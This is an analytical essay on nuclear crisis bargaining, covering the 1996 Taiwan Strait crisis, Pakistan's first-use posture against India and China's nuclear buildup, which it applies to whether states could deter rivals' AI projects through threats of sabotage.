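Early in January 1996 Chas Freeman, a former US assistant secretary of defense who visited China that winter, told Clinton's national security adviser that China's military had prepared a plan to fire one conventional missile a day at Taiwan for thirty days. Freeman also quoted a Chinese official as saying that China could do this without fear of American intervention, because American leaders "care more about Los Angeles than they do about Taiwan". Patrick Tyler reported this in the New York Times on January 24, and a senator had the story printed in the Congressional Record (1996). Later retellings often replace "Taiwan" with "Taipei", its capital.

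Tyler did not name the official. The Washington Times (2005) identified him as General Xiong Guangkai and described the remark as an implicit threat to use nuclear weapons against Los Angeles if the United States intervened. Freeman had also called it an indirect nuclear threat, but later gave a fuller version in which it sounds more defensive. In that version, the officer recalled that the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when China could not hit back, and said such threats would no longer work now that China could.

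In the defensive version, China was claiming only that its missiles canceled out American nuclear threats, leaving it freer to use conventional force against Taiwan. In the harsher version, it was threatening to start a nuclear war if American conventional forces came to Taiwan's aid. Starting one would have broken China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States could have destroyed China in return. The defensive version is therefore easier to believe, though an officer trying to keep the Americans out may not have minded if they thought he meant the harsher one.

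Either way, the official was comparing stakes. Freeman told Tyler that senior Chinese had said China would sacrifice "millions of men" and "entire cities" to keep the country united, and that Americans would not do the same. People who want a rival to stay out of a war have an obvious reason to say such things. Simon's 1996 statement to the US Senate, *China Threatens Taiwan*, included a New York Times editorial that called China's warnings perhaps "nine-tenths diplomatic bluff".

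Clinton did worry about nuclear war. In late February the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on military options up to the use of nuclear weapons. Several people who were there remember him saying, "We've got to do all we can to avoid this." He still ordered the carriers to sail within two weeks, though the fear of escalation probably affected where they went.

### The nuclear balance in 1996

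The United States had about 11,000 nuclear warheads in 1996, and outside estimates put China's arsenal at a little over 200. The ratio was around 50 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 today. Most of China's weapons could not reach the American mainland. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* described nearly 180 1960s-vintage nuclear-capable aircraft with ranges of up to 1,900 miles, and a modest force of liquid-fueled missiles that China was working to replace. Probably fewer than twenty of those missiles could hit Los Angeles.

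The United States also had much stronger conventional forces, and Perry said publicly that China was not capable of invading Taiwan. If strength decided such disputes, China should have gained nothing.

### Why both sides could claim success

Ross argues that both governments got what they wanted because they wanted different things. China wanted policy changes. It aimed to stop the United States from encouraging Taiwan's independence movement and to make Taiwan's leaders and voters more cautious. The United States wanted to show China and its own Asian allies that it would still use its military power in the region.

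American policy did change after the crisis. Washington restricted what Taiwanese leaders could do when they passed through the United States. In 1995 American officials had told China to set the subject of Taiwan aside if it wanted a summit, but in 1997 and 1998 they negotiated over Taiwan as part of two state visits. In Shanghai, Clinton became the first US president to say publicly that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

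The United States gained too. The carriers surprised many Chinese leaders, who from then on had to assume that the United States would almost certainly intervene if China attacked Taiwan. A few well-informed Chinese began to question whether China should use force if Taiwan declared independence. Ross found that the deployment also reassured American allies in Asia, though they avoided praising it too openly.

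China's success is the weaker of the two. Clinton's statement in Shanghai announced no new policy. In a private letter to China's president in August 1995, he had written that the United States "opposed" Taiwan's independence, which was stronger than his public promise in 1998 not to support it. Lee stayed in office, and in 1999 he infuriated Beijing by calling relations between Taiwan and China "special state-to-state" relations. Much of Ross's evidence for Chinese satisfaction comes from interviews with unnamed policy advisers in Beijing, who were unlikely to call their government's boldest move in years a failure. But Washington sided with China over Lee's 1999 statement, which it might not have done before the crisis.

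The gains also had drawbacks for both countries. The Pentagon made planning for a war with China a priority, and China put more missiles opposite Taiwan and bought Russian destroyers armed with a weapon meant to deter the United States from sending carriers. Since the two governments ended up roughly where they had been before Lee's visit, Ross concludes that the confrontation was unnecessary.

So the crisis does not show that the side with higher stakes wins. China cared more about Taiwan itself, and its leaders thought this gave them greater resolve. According to Gunness and Saunders, these leaders did not fully understand how much America's alliances and other interests in Asia would affect its decisions. By firing missiles close to Taiwan's ports, China turned a dispute over the island's legal status into a test of whether American promises could be trusted, which the United States cared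 about a great deal.

### How much risk a side will accept

A simple formula makes the argument about stakes more precise. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used a version of it in lectures on blackmail in 1959. Suppose a government in a crisis can back down or stand firm. Backing down gives it an outcome worth $B$. Standing firm leads to disaster, worth $D$, with probability $p$, and otherwise the other side gives way and the government wins, which is worth $W$. Standing firm is better on average if

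$$pD + (1-p)W > B$$

which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{W-B}{W-D}$$

The right-hand side is the government's critical risk, the highest chance of disaster it will accept before backing down. The numerator is what it would lose by giving way, and the denominator is what it would lose in a disaster. The table sets $W$ at 0 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Government | Backing down ($B$) | Disaster ($D$) | Critical risk |
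|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot about the dispute | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| Cares little | −5 | −100 | 5% |
| Cares little, but has nuclear superiority | −5 | −20 | 25% |

If the danger grows as a crisis goes on, the government that cares little about the outcome should give way when the risk reaches 5%, long before its rival does. When the Chinese official mentioned Los Angeles, he was predicting that the United States would give way first.

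In the third row, nuclear superiority helps the government by limiting the damage it would suffer in a war. Its critical risk rises fivefold but remains below its rival's. To match its rival, it would have to cut its losses in a disaster to 12.5, an eighth of the original figure.

The stronger side could also come to care more. If backing down is worth −10 to it instead of −5, its critical risk with superiority is 50%, and the rival should give way first. American officials made a similar argument in March 1996 when they said that doing nothing would damage the country's reputation throughout Asia. Superiority can also lower the rival's critical risk. If the stronger side's arsenal would make a war twice as bad for the government in the first row, a disaster is worth −200 to that government and its critical risk falls to 20%.

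Governments do not have numbers like these for themselves, let alone for their rivals. A government that thinks its rival's critical risk is 5% when it is 50% may keep pushing until there is a war. The formula also assumes that one side's win is the other's loss. In the Taiwan crisis a third outcome was possible, since the United States could send carriers to protect its reputation and then reassure China about Taiwan's independence.

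### Two studies of nuclear weapons and bargaining

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seemed to contradict each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) found that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a nuclear crisis. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) found that nuclear weapons do not make threats more successful.

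Kroenig's theory is close to the third row of the table. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will run a greater risk of one. Superiority therefore works by changing the balance of resolve. Kroenig tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, which give 52 observations because the data count each pair of opponents once from each side. He also found some support for the idea that political stakes affect the result. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

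Sechser and Fuhrmann collected more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behavior. The threats succeeded about 20% of the time when the state making them had nuclear weapons, and about 32% of the time when it did not. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no clear advantage for either group. They argued that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could punish a refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both, since they would ruin disputed territory and using them would also badly hurt the attacker.

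| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises | More than 200 threats |
| Who faces whom | Nuclear states against each other | Any states, most without nuclear weapons |
| Comparison | More warheads with fewer | Having nuclear weapons with not having them |
| Success means | Achieving one's basic goals | Making the other side meet a demand |

These differences are big enough for both findings to be true. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it achieves its goals, and its goal may be to keep what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only when a state gets the other side to do something. A larger arsenal might help a government hold out in a crisis with another nuclear power but be useless for extracting concessions from a country that doesn't believe anyone would use nuclear weapons over the issue. Very few of the threats Sechser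 and Fuhrmann study are between nuclear powers, so their results are weak evidence about whether 11,000 warheads are better than 200.

Kroenig's evidence for that comparison is thin. It covers only twenty crises, and the 52 observations are not independent, because one side's result is closely tied to the other's and some crises supply several pairs. In many of these crises the United States had more warheads, but it usually had a stronger navy and economy too. In 1996 American ships could operate near Taiwan in a way that Chinese ships could not have operated near Hawaii. If the United States won that crisis, its naval advantage is enough to explain why. If Ross is right that both sides achieved their goals, the crisis is not evidence that nuclear superiority helps.

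Later work has not settled the dispute. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev revisited the 2013 studies in *Survivability Not Superiority* and, as their title indicates, emphasized whether a state's weapons could survive an attack. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, which examines who starts crises, also casts doubt on the value of a larger arsenal. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that most case studies of bargaining between nuclear powers have found little benefit in superiority, while the statistical studies conflict. One explanation, from *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), is that nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so the answer depends on which crises researchers include and how they classify the results.

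Under the formula, superiority should matter when it greatly reduces the damage a country would suffer, and when the two sides have roughly equal stakes. It should matter much less when a few surviving weapons could still destroy cities the leader cannot bear to lose. Twenty crises are too few to separate those situations.

### Which government cares more about AI

The same comparison applies when one government threatens to sabotage another's AI project. The United States has far more compute, but China might still deter it from racing, or be more willing to attack, if China cared much more about the outcome than the United States did.

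The evidence on what Beijing wants is mixed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examined whether China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. It found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government. But AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it may never be. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

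Wanting to build AGI is different from fearing that a rival will, so this does not necessarily mean that the United States cares more. For a would-be saboteur, the formula counts how bad it would be to back down and let the other side finish. A Chinese leader with little interest in building AGI could still be horrified by an American monopoly on it. Delaney argues that most governments put their own sovereignty above everything else, and that China would therefore go to extraordinary lengths, including taking large risks, to avoid permanent subordination to the United States. American promises not to exploit such a lead would not help much, because nothing could make the United States keep them once it had won.

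In its strongest form, this argument implies that a state facing permanent subordination would run almost any risk. That follows only if subordination is nearly as bad as nuclear war. If a leader rates subordination at −90 and nuclear war at −100, the critical risk is 90%. Some leaders might see it that way, particularly if they expected to lose power and perhaps their lives. But the Soviet Union's leaders let their empire and then their country fall apart without starting a war, despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

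Subordination is also only a possibility when a government has to decide. A leader who rates it at −90 but gives it a 30% chance should value backing down at −27, which lowers the critical risk to 27%. The chance will look smaller to a government that doubts superintelligence is coming or expects to catch up soon after a rival gets there. It may also look smaller if CNAS is right that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. These doubts are a large part of why Delaney gives only about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will hold back American AI by six months or more.

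American stakes are no easier to judge. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, which would make the United States more likely to back down. But Chinese leaders reasoned the same way about Taiwan in 1996. If China attacked American data centers, Washington would have to decide both whether a lead in AI was worth a war and whether to let a rival attack the United States and get what it wanted. And if China were about to finish first, Americans would have the same fear of subordination. CNAS advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

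If both governments fear subordination that much, the balance of resolve will favor neither. Each would have a critical risk near 90%, so neither would back down until war was almost certain. Such fear is more likely late in the race, when the danger is easier to believe in. China would then be most willing to attack when destroying chip supplies had become less effective.

Much sabotage would not test anyone's resolve. A government that will accept at most a 5% risk of disaster can still order a cyberattack that it thinks has a 1% chance of leading to war. Differences in resolve start to matter when quiet methods have failed and a government has to decide whether to launch missiles.

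## Threats to escalate first: Pakistan's nuclear posture against India

A government that expects to lose a conventional war can try to persuade its rival that the war would turn nuclear. NATO did this in Europe during the Cold War, when it thought Soviet armies would overwhelm its own. Pakistan has done it against India since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Narang calls this posture asymmetric escalation, meaning a threat of early nuclear use against a conventional attack. It is one of three he finds among smaller nuclear powers. *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), an exchange between Narang and three reviewers of his book, sets out how the three differ.

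| Posture | What the state threatens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To move toward nuclear use unless a powerful friend intervenes | Israel until 1991, Pakistan before 1998 |
| Assured retaliation | To hit back after a nuclear attack | China, India |
| Asymmetric escalation | To use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack | France, Pakistan since 1998 |

In Narang's theory, a state with a reliable patron chooses the catalytic posture because it is cheap. A state with no such patron and a stronger enemy next door has little choice but asymmetric escalation. Pakistan moved from the first situation to the second after the United States cut off military aid in 1990.

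### What the threat requires

Although India could destroy Pakistan in return, Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first can work even if India thinks Pakistan probably would not carry it out. According to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of deterrence, the risk that a conventional war might turn nuclear by accident can substitute for conventional forces when deterrence depends on the losses a war would inflict. Suppose that a limited invasion would bring India a gain worth 10 and conventional losses of 6. A 1% chance of a nuclear exchange with losses of 1,000 would raise India's expected losses from 6 to 16, which is more than it would gain.

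Pakistan has tried to make that risk look real with short-range weapons. In 2011 it announced a test of the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 70 kilometers, meant for use against Indian troops on or near the battlefield. A government that would not dare to destroy Delhi might still fire a Nasr at an Indian tank column inside its own territory. *India's Counterforce Temptations* (Clary and Narang, 2019) cites satellite images suggesting that Pakistan keeps Nasr batteries in garrisons near the border.

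Such weapons are hard to control. A battery near the front has to fire before Indian troops overrun it, and it may have lost contact with headquarters by then. Early in a crisis, its commanders may therefore need warheads and some authority to use them. Pakistani officials insist that control stays centralized. The Belfer Center's *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, a policy brief on Narang's research, warns that making the threat believable creates serious risks of theft and of accidental or unauthorized use, especially during a crisis.

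Pakistan also keeps its thresholds vague. In January 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, told two visiting Italian physicists that it would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake. The physicists reported four situations in which that might happen:

- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces.
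- India strangles its economy.
- India destabilizes it politically or causes large-scale internal subversion.

Kidwai did not define "large" or "strangles". If he had, India could have planned an attack that stopped just short of the threshold. But a list this broad also includes threats that are hard to believe. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system, on which Pakistan's farms depend. Pakistan called this an act of war but did not treat it as grounds for nuclear use. The suspension tested the economic threshold only weakly, because India doesn't yet have the dams to hold back much of the water.

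### Six crises since 1999

The table draws mainly on *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), in which the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood compares six crises. The Line of Control is the military boundary that divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan.

| Crisis | India's military action | Pakistan's reply | What India refrained from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Ground and air attacks on Pakistani troops on India's side of the line | Fought, then withdrew | Crossing the Line of Control |
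| 2001–02 | Mobilized its army for months | Mobilized too | Attacking at all |
| Mumbai, 2008 | None | None needed | Attacking at all |
| Uri, 2016 | Night raids just across the Line of Control | Denied that they had happened | Striking beyond Kashmir |
| Balakot, 2019 | One air strike beyond Kashmir | Air raid the next day | Striking military targets |
| May 2025 | Missile and drone strikes on militant sites, then on airfields | Missile and drone strikes on Indian bases | Sending troops or crewed aircraft across |

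The Kargil conflict began when Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants occupied heights above the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. India attacked uphill and ordered its air force to stay on its own side of the Line of Control. At the end of May 1999, Pakistan's foreign secretary said that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", though a spokesman soon denied that he had meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, a former White House official, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and India both denied that there had been any.

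Fear of escalation probably contributed to India's restraint. But India was also regaining the heights without crossing the Line of Control, and its restraint won it foreign support. When Pakistan's prime minister flew to Washington in July to ask for help, President Clinton told him to withdraw. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have limited the war, but they did not enable Pakistan to keep the territory it had seized.

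In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan and sent its army to the border, where the two sides eventually had nearly a million soldiers. India's main attacking forces took over a month to arrive. By then Pakistan had mobilized, and the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, was trying to calm both sides. India again came close to attacking in May 2002, after gunmen killed 34 soldiers and family members at an army camp. The crisis eased in June, when Musharraf, now president, promised an American envoy that he would stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir.

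There is direct evidence that nuclear weapons affected India's decision in this crisis. Brajesh Mishra, then India's national security adviser, recalled being "fairly certain" that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border, though he doubted it would follow through. Musharraf boasted that he had defeated India without a war. The Indian army instead blamed its own slowness and worked on plans, known as Cold Start, for smaller forces to make shallow attacks within days, before foreign governments could intervene and without threatening Pakistan's survival. Indian officials denied having adopted Cold Start, but Pakistan used it to justify the Nasr.

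Pakistan's nuclear posture may not be the main reason India did not retaliate militarily for the attack on Mumbai in November 2008, though the case looks at first like the posture's clearest success. Ten men from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed more than 160 people. Clary and Narang think Prime Minister Manmohan Singh held back because any attack painful enough to deter Pakistan's army might have provoked a nuclear response. Sood heard that explanation from officials in Delhi, but also heard that India could not hit the group's leaders precisely enough to avoid killing civilians and expected American pressure to achieve more. India's later behavior fits the second explanation better, since it began to strike once it had better means of doing so.

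In September 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, five Indian teams raided camps across the Line of Control and returned before dawn. Pakistan denied that any raid had happened, and so avoided having to retaliate.

In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, outside the disputed territory. The jets spent four minutes in Pakistani airspace. Pakistan sent aircraft across the Line of Control the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. It also announced a meeting of its nuclear command authority. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, later wrote that each side believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons and that American officials needed several hours to convince them otherwise. Pakistan returned the pilot within days, and both governments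 claimed success.

The fighting in May 2025 went much further. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians at a tourist spot in Kashmir on April 22. On May 7 India struck nine sites, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. It told Pakistan that it had avoided military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India denied this at first but later acknowledged some losses. Over the next three nights both sides attacked with drones and missiles, and on May 10 India hit nine airfields across Pakistan.

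A ceasefire began that afternoon. US Vice President JD Vance had said on May 8 that the war was none of America's business, but the US government changed its position within a day, partly because of reports that Pakistan was about to convene its nuclear command. Pakistan's defense minister said no such meeting took place. India insists that the two militaries arranged the ceasefire themselves, but Pakistan thanked President Trump for it.

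Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan took any of the steps toward using a nuclear weapon in these crises. They regard most of what others call nuclear signaling, including missile tests, as noise meant to warn India and outsiders. If they are right, Pakistan's threat depends less on visible preparations than on what everyone knows might happen in a larger war. The threat also still works partly by drawing in Washington, much as the catalytic posture did.

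### Does asymmetric escalation deter?

*What Does it Take to Deter?* (Narang 2013) statistically compares how often other states started or escalated conflicts with nuclear powers that had different postures. Only asymmetric escalation deterred states from doing both. Small arsenals deterred little, and even assured retaliation failed to deter intense conventional attacks. This is evidence against the idea that merely having nuclear weapons is enough to deter conventional war.

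Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, considered the statistics the weakest part of Narang's case. A dangerous neighbor affects both the posture a state chooses and its chance of being attacked, so a comparison of postures may partly reflect how dangerous each state's neighbors are. Narang replied that he had controlled for the balance of conventional power. He added that the states in the most danger choose asymmetric escalation, so his method should understate how well that posture works.

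That is a good answer about dangerous neighbors, but it doesn't deal with the other ways these states differ. The data include more than a million observations of pairs of countries, but only two regional powers, France and Pakistan, had the posture. France had NATO allies between itself and the Soviet army, which could explain why nobody attacked it. The result also depends on what counts as success. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, pointed out that Pakistan's earlier catalytic posture did not stop India from moving troops in the crises of 1987 and 1990, but India didn't invade either time. Since the study appeared, India has attacked territory held by Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

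### The stability–instability paradox

If two governments are both confident that neither will start a nuclear war, smaller wars between them become safer to fight. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested it with data on nuclear arsenals and found that conventional conflict was substantially more likely when the nuclear balance was more stable.

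Asymmetric escalation is an attempt to get around the paradox by deliberately making the nuclear balance less stable, so that a conventional attack on Pakistan is no longer safe. But the same risk also makes it dangerous for India to punish Pakistan for attacks by militants. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, concluded that the posture may give Pakistan the most deterrence available, but that it has also let Pakistan pursue its aims against India more aggressively and has caused more frequent and intense crises. Indian intelligence analysts had predicted something like this in the early 1990s, according to Clary and Narang.

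Pakistan denies sponsoring the attacks, and the insurgency in Kashmir began years before the 1998 tests. Still, Kargil is hard to explain without the paradox. Pakistan's army sent its own soldiers across the Line of Control a year after the tests, apparently expecting that India would not respond with a wider war.

India relies on the same logic when it carries out limited strikes, believing that Pakistan won't start a nuclear war over a bombed training camp or a damaged runway.

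### India's interest in counterforce

Pakistan's short-range weapons also created a problem for India's nuclear planners. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to retaliate massively if anyone uses them against its territory or its troops. But it is hard to believe that an Indian leader would kill millions of Pakistani civilians because Pakistan had used one small weapon against Indian tanks on Pakistani soil. If India answered with one small weapon of its own, Pakistan could still destroy Indian cities with its long-range missiles.

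Clary and Narang argue that this problem has drawn India toward counterforce. Pakistan had perhaps several dozen long-range nuclear weapons, few enough that destroying them in one large strike looked possible. But if Pakistan expected such a strike, it would have reason to fire everything first, so India would have to strike before Pakistan did. This might explain why several senior Indians have questioned the no-first-use promise. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 of a "potential gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that an enemy launch was imminent. That November the defense minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, though he said he was speaking personally.

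India's forces changed too. Between 2003 and 2018, its stockpile grew from 30–40 warheads to 130–140, and the best resolution of its own satellite images improved from 5.8 meters to 0.65 meters. India acquired more accurate missiles and worked on missile defenses. It also put some missiles in sealed canisters, probably with warheads already attached. Retired officers told Clary and Narang that India could launch part of its force within minutes.

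Many analysts dismissed the argument, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. They doubted that any shift was happening or that India could carry out such a strike. They had some reason to, since many of the statements come from retired officials, the official doctrine has not changed, and India needs many of the same weapons and satellites against China. The evidence that India has wanted the option of such a strike is therefore weaker than the evidence that it has been acquiring the means to carry one out.

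Clary and Narang doubt that an Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear forces would work. Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft normally use four airfields but could disperse to dozens. Pakistan also has underground storage sites that might hold many warheads or none, and India would have to attack every site. If India had a 95% chance of destroying each of 40 long-range launchers, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 40 would be about 13%.

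They expected Pakistan to respond by building more weapons and dispersing them in riskier ways. Its arsenal has grown more slowly than some analysts feared. Clary and Narang cited estimates that it might reach 250 warheads by 2025, but SIPRI's current estimate is 170, slightly below India's. Pakistan has also tried to make its arsenal more survivable in other ways. In January 2017 it tested a missile meant to carry several warheads and a cruise missile for submarines. Neither fully solves the problem, because a missile with several warheads is a more valuable target and submarines in port are easy to hit early in a war.

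### Wider strikes with an outer limit

India's strikes have widened each time, from raids just inside Pakistani-held Kashmir to a single air strike beyond it and then to strikes on airfields across Pakistan. On May 12, 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had only paused its operation and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan's threat of first use has not protected it from air strikes.

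Pakistan's threat to escalate first may still protect it from invasion. In none of these crises have Indian troops tried to seize Pakistani territory or India tried to destroy a large part of Pakistan's forces, which are the first two of Kidwai's four thresholds for nuclear use. Other explanations are possible. Sood thinks neither army could now take ground in Kashmir even in a conventional war, and India has little obvious use for conquered land in Punjab. But Mishra's account of 2002 suggests that the nuclear risk was part of the reason for India's restraint.

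Pakistan's threat to escalate first also makes India's limited strikes less effective. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional force can coerce a nuclear rival only if the attacker wins something while holding back, and that asymmetric escalation forces the attacker to hold back more. In 1999 India did not let its pilots cross the Line of Control to attack Pakistani supply routes. In 2025 India's opening strikes did not target Pakistan's air defenses, which probably made it easier for Pakistan to shoot down Indian aircraft. India has not stopped the militant attacks either.

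Indian leaders could easily become overconfident because none of the three rounds of strikes since 2016 led to nuclear use, but three cases cannot show that the risk is small. If each round had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three would still have been 73%. The risk was probably also higher in 2025 than in 2016, because India hit bases with likely nuclear missions and Pakistan could not have ruled out that India was trying to weaken its nuclear forces.

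Both countries have been preparing for another conflict. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, including the Fatah series it fired at India in May. A different command controls its nuclear missiles. The new force suggests that Pakistan's leaders no longer expect nuclear threats to prevent Indian air and missile strikes and want a stronger conventional reply. Such a reply would make nuclear weapons less necessary early in a war, but it would also let both countries do more damage before either had to stop.

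Modi's promise to treat terrorism as an act of war has not made retaliation automatic. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. India called it terrorism but did not officially blame Pakistan, and it did not attack.

### Red lines for AI

States that wanted to deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage would also need thresholds. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that there is no clear place to set one, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. They call this a "salami slicing problem", meaning that a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

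David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay on MAIM, explains why the slices are so thin. A lab that builds a better programming model has also built a better AI researcher, even if it didn't mean to. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. It could threaten sabotage to make the rival accept inspections, but Abecassis points out that this is circular, because the government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

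Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague and still deter, just as people obey laws that use words like "reasonable" without defining them. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold and propose using fully automated AI research as the threshold instead.

Pakistan's experience supports part of this reply. Kidwai's thresholds have no numbers, and Indian leaders seem to have taken at least the one about territory seriously. But India also did what Wildeford and Delaney describe and attacked in steps, none of which was worth a nuclear war to Pakistan. By 2025 it was doing things that would have seemed reckless in 2008.

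South Asia also has natural stopping points that AI research lacks. The Line of Control, the international border and the difference between a militant camp and an airbase are obvious to both sides, and Pakistan knew within hours which of these thresholds India had crossed. A lab might let its models do half its research, then 80%, then 95%, with no comparable boundary on the way to full automation.

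Abecassis also objects that automated research comes too late to serve as the line. If it led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would have no time to respond. Even over the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a government that wasn't sure it would notice in time would be tempted to attack before its rival reached the line. Pakistan has less reason to attack early, because it could wait for an invasion to begin and still have weapons to use.

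Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if rivals misunderstand each other, one can use an early act of sabotage to warn the other that it has gone too far. India and Pakistan have used force this way. In 2016 and 2025, India attacked, then told Pakistan's military what it had done and that it intended to stop. That worked because Pakistan knew who had attacked and why. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, even if it slows a project down. A lab that finds a corrupted training run may not know which government objected, or to what, and may even think the corruption was its own mistake.

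Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack as an example of a vague threat that works, but this example also counts against them. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy as a reason China might not dare to sabotage a US project. If the ambiguity deters attacks on power grids, it could also deter attacks on data centers, which would protect the state that is racing.

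Repeated low-level sabotage may be more likely than peace or a decisive attack. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects have continued more slowly. India and Pakistan have had a similar pattern of limited violence for decades, but neither was getting closer to a permanent victory.

Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. A rival could see a breach about as easily as Pakistan can see tanks crossing the border, but the threat to enforce the line would be less credible. Pakistan's threat is credible mainly because it applies when the country's survival is in danger. A government that drew its line at large data centers would have to threaten to attack buildings that mostly serve ordinary customers,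 years before any such danger was clear.

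## How an exposed side escapes: China's nuclear buildup since 2020

Pakistan makes up for its weakness by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. China promises never to use them first, so it needs weapons that can survive an attack, but for decades it had very few. In 2013 it used none of Wu's four ways of making retaliation certain. It has since made progress on at least three, by building more weapons, sending submarines on patrol and preparing to launch on warning of an attack.

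### The size of the arsenal

Most public discussion of China's arsenal relies on three sets of estimates. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual report on China's military. SIPRI counts warheads each January, and its latest figure for China is 620, up from 600 a year earlier (Choi 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the total at about 600, with more in production.

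| Date | Estimated warheads | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 290 | Zhang |
| Around 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| May 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon |
| End of 2024 | Low 600s | Pentagon |
| January 2025 | 600 | SIPRI |
| January 2026 | 620 | SIPRI |
| July 2026 | About 600 | Bulletin |
| 2030 (projection) | More than 1,000 | Pentagon |

The Pentagon starts from a lower number, so by its count the arsenal almost tripled in about four years. Zhang's starting point implies it has slightly more than doubled in seven. The recent figures agree closely, but this is less reassuring because they are not fully independent. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda worked on both the SIPRI and the Bulletin estimates, and outside researchers depend on the Pentagon for much of what satellite images don't show.

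Growth also seems to have slowed. In *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) noted that the Pentagon saw slower warhead production in 2024 than in earlier years. If China added only 20 warheads in 2025, as SIPRI's figures suggest, it would need to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. Korda still finds that projection increasingly plausible. The Pentagon once expected about 1,500 warheads by 2035 but has not repeated that forecast since 2022.

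Plutonium could limit China's buildup, because China cannot currently produce much of it. Two new reactors at Xiapu would change that, and recent satellite images suggest the first may be running. Zhang thinks a shortage of material limits China less than people often assume.

### Silos, submarines and warning satellites

In 2021 private researchers studying satellite images found that China was building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. The fields can hold about 320 solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Korda and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in commercial images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have learned it from spies or intercepted communications.

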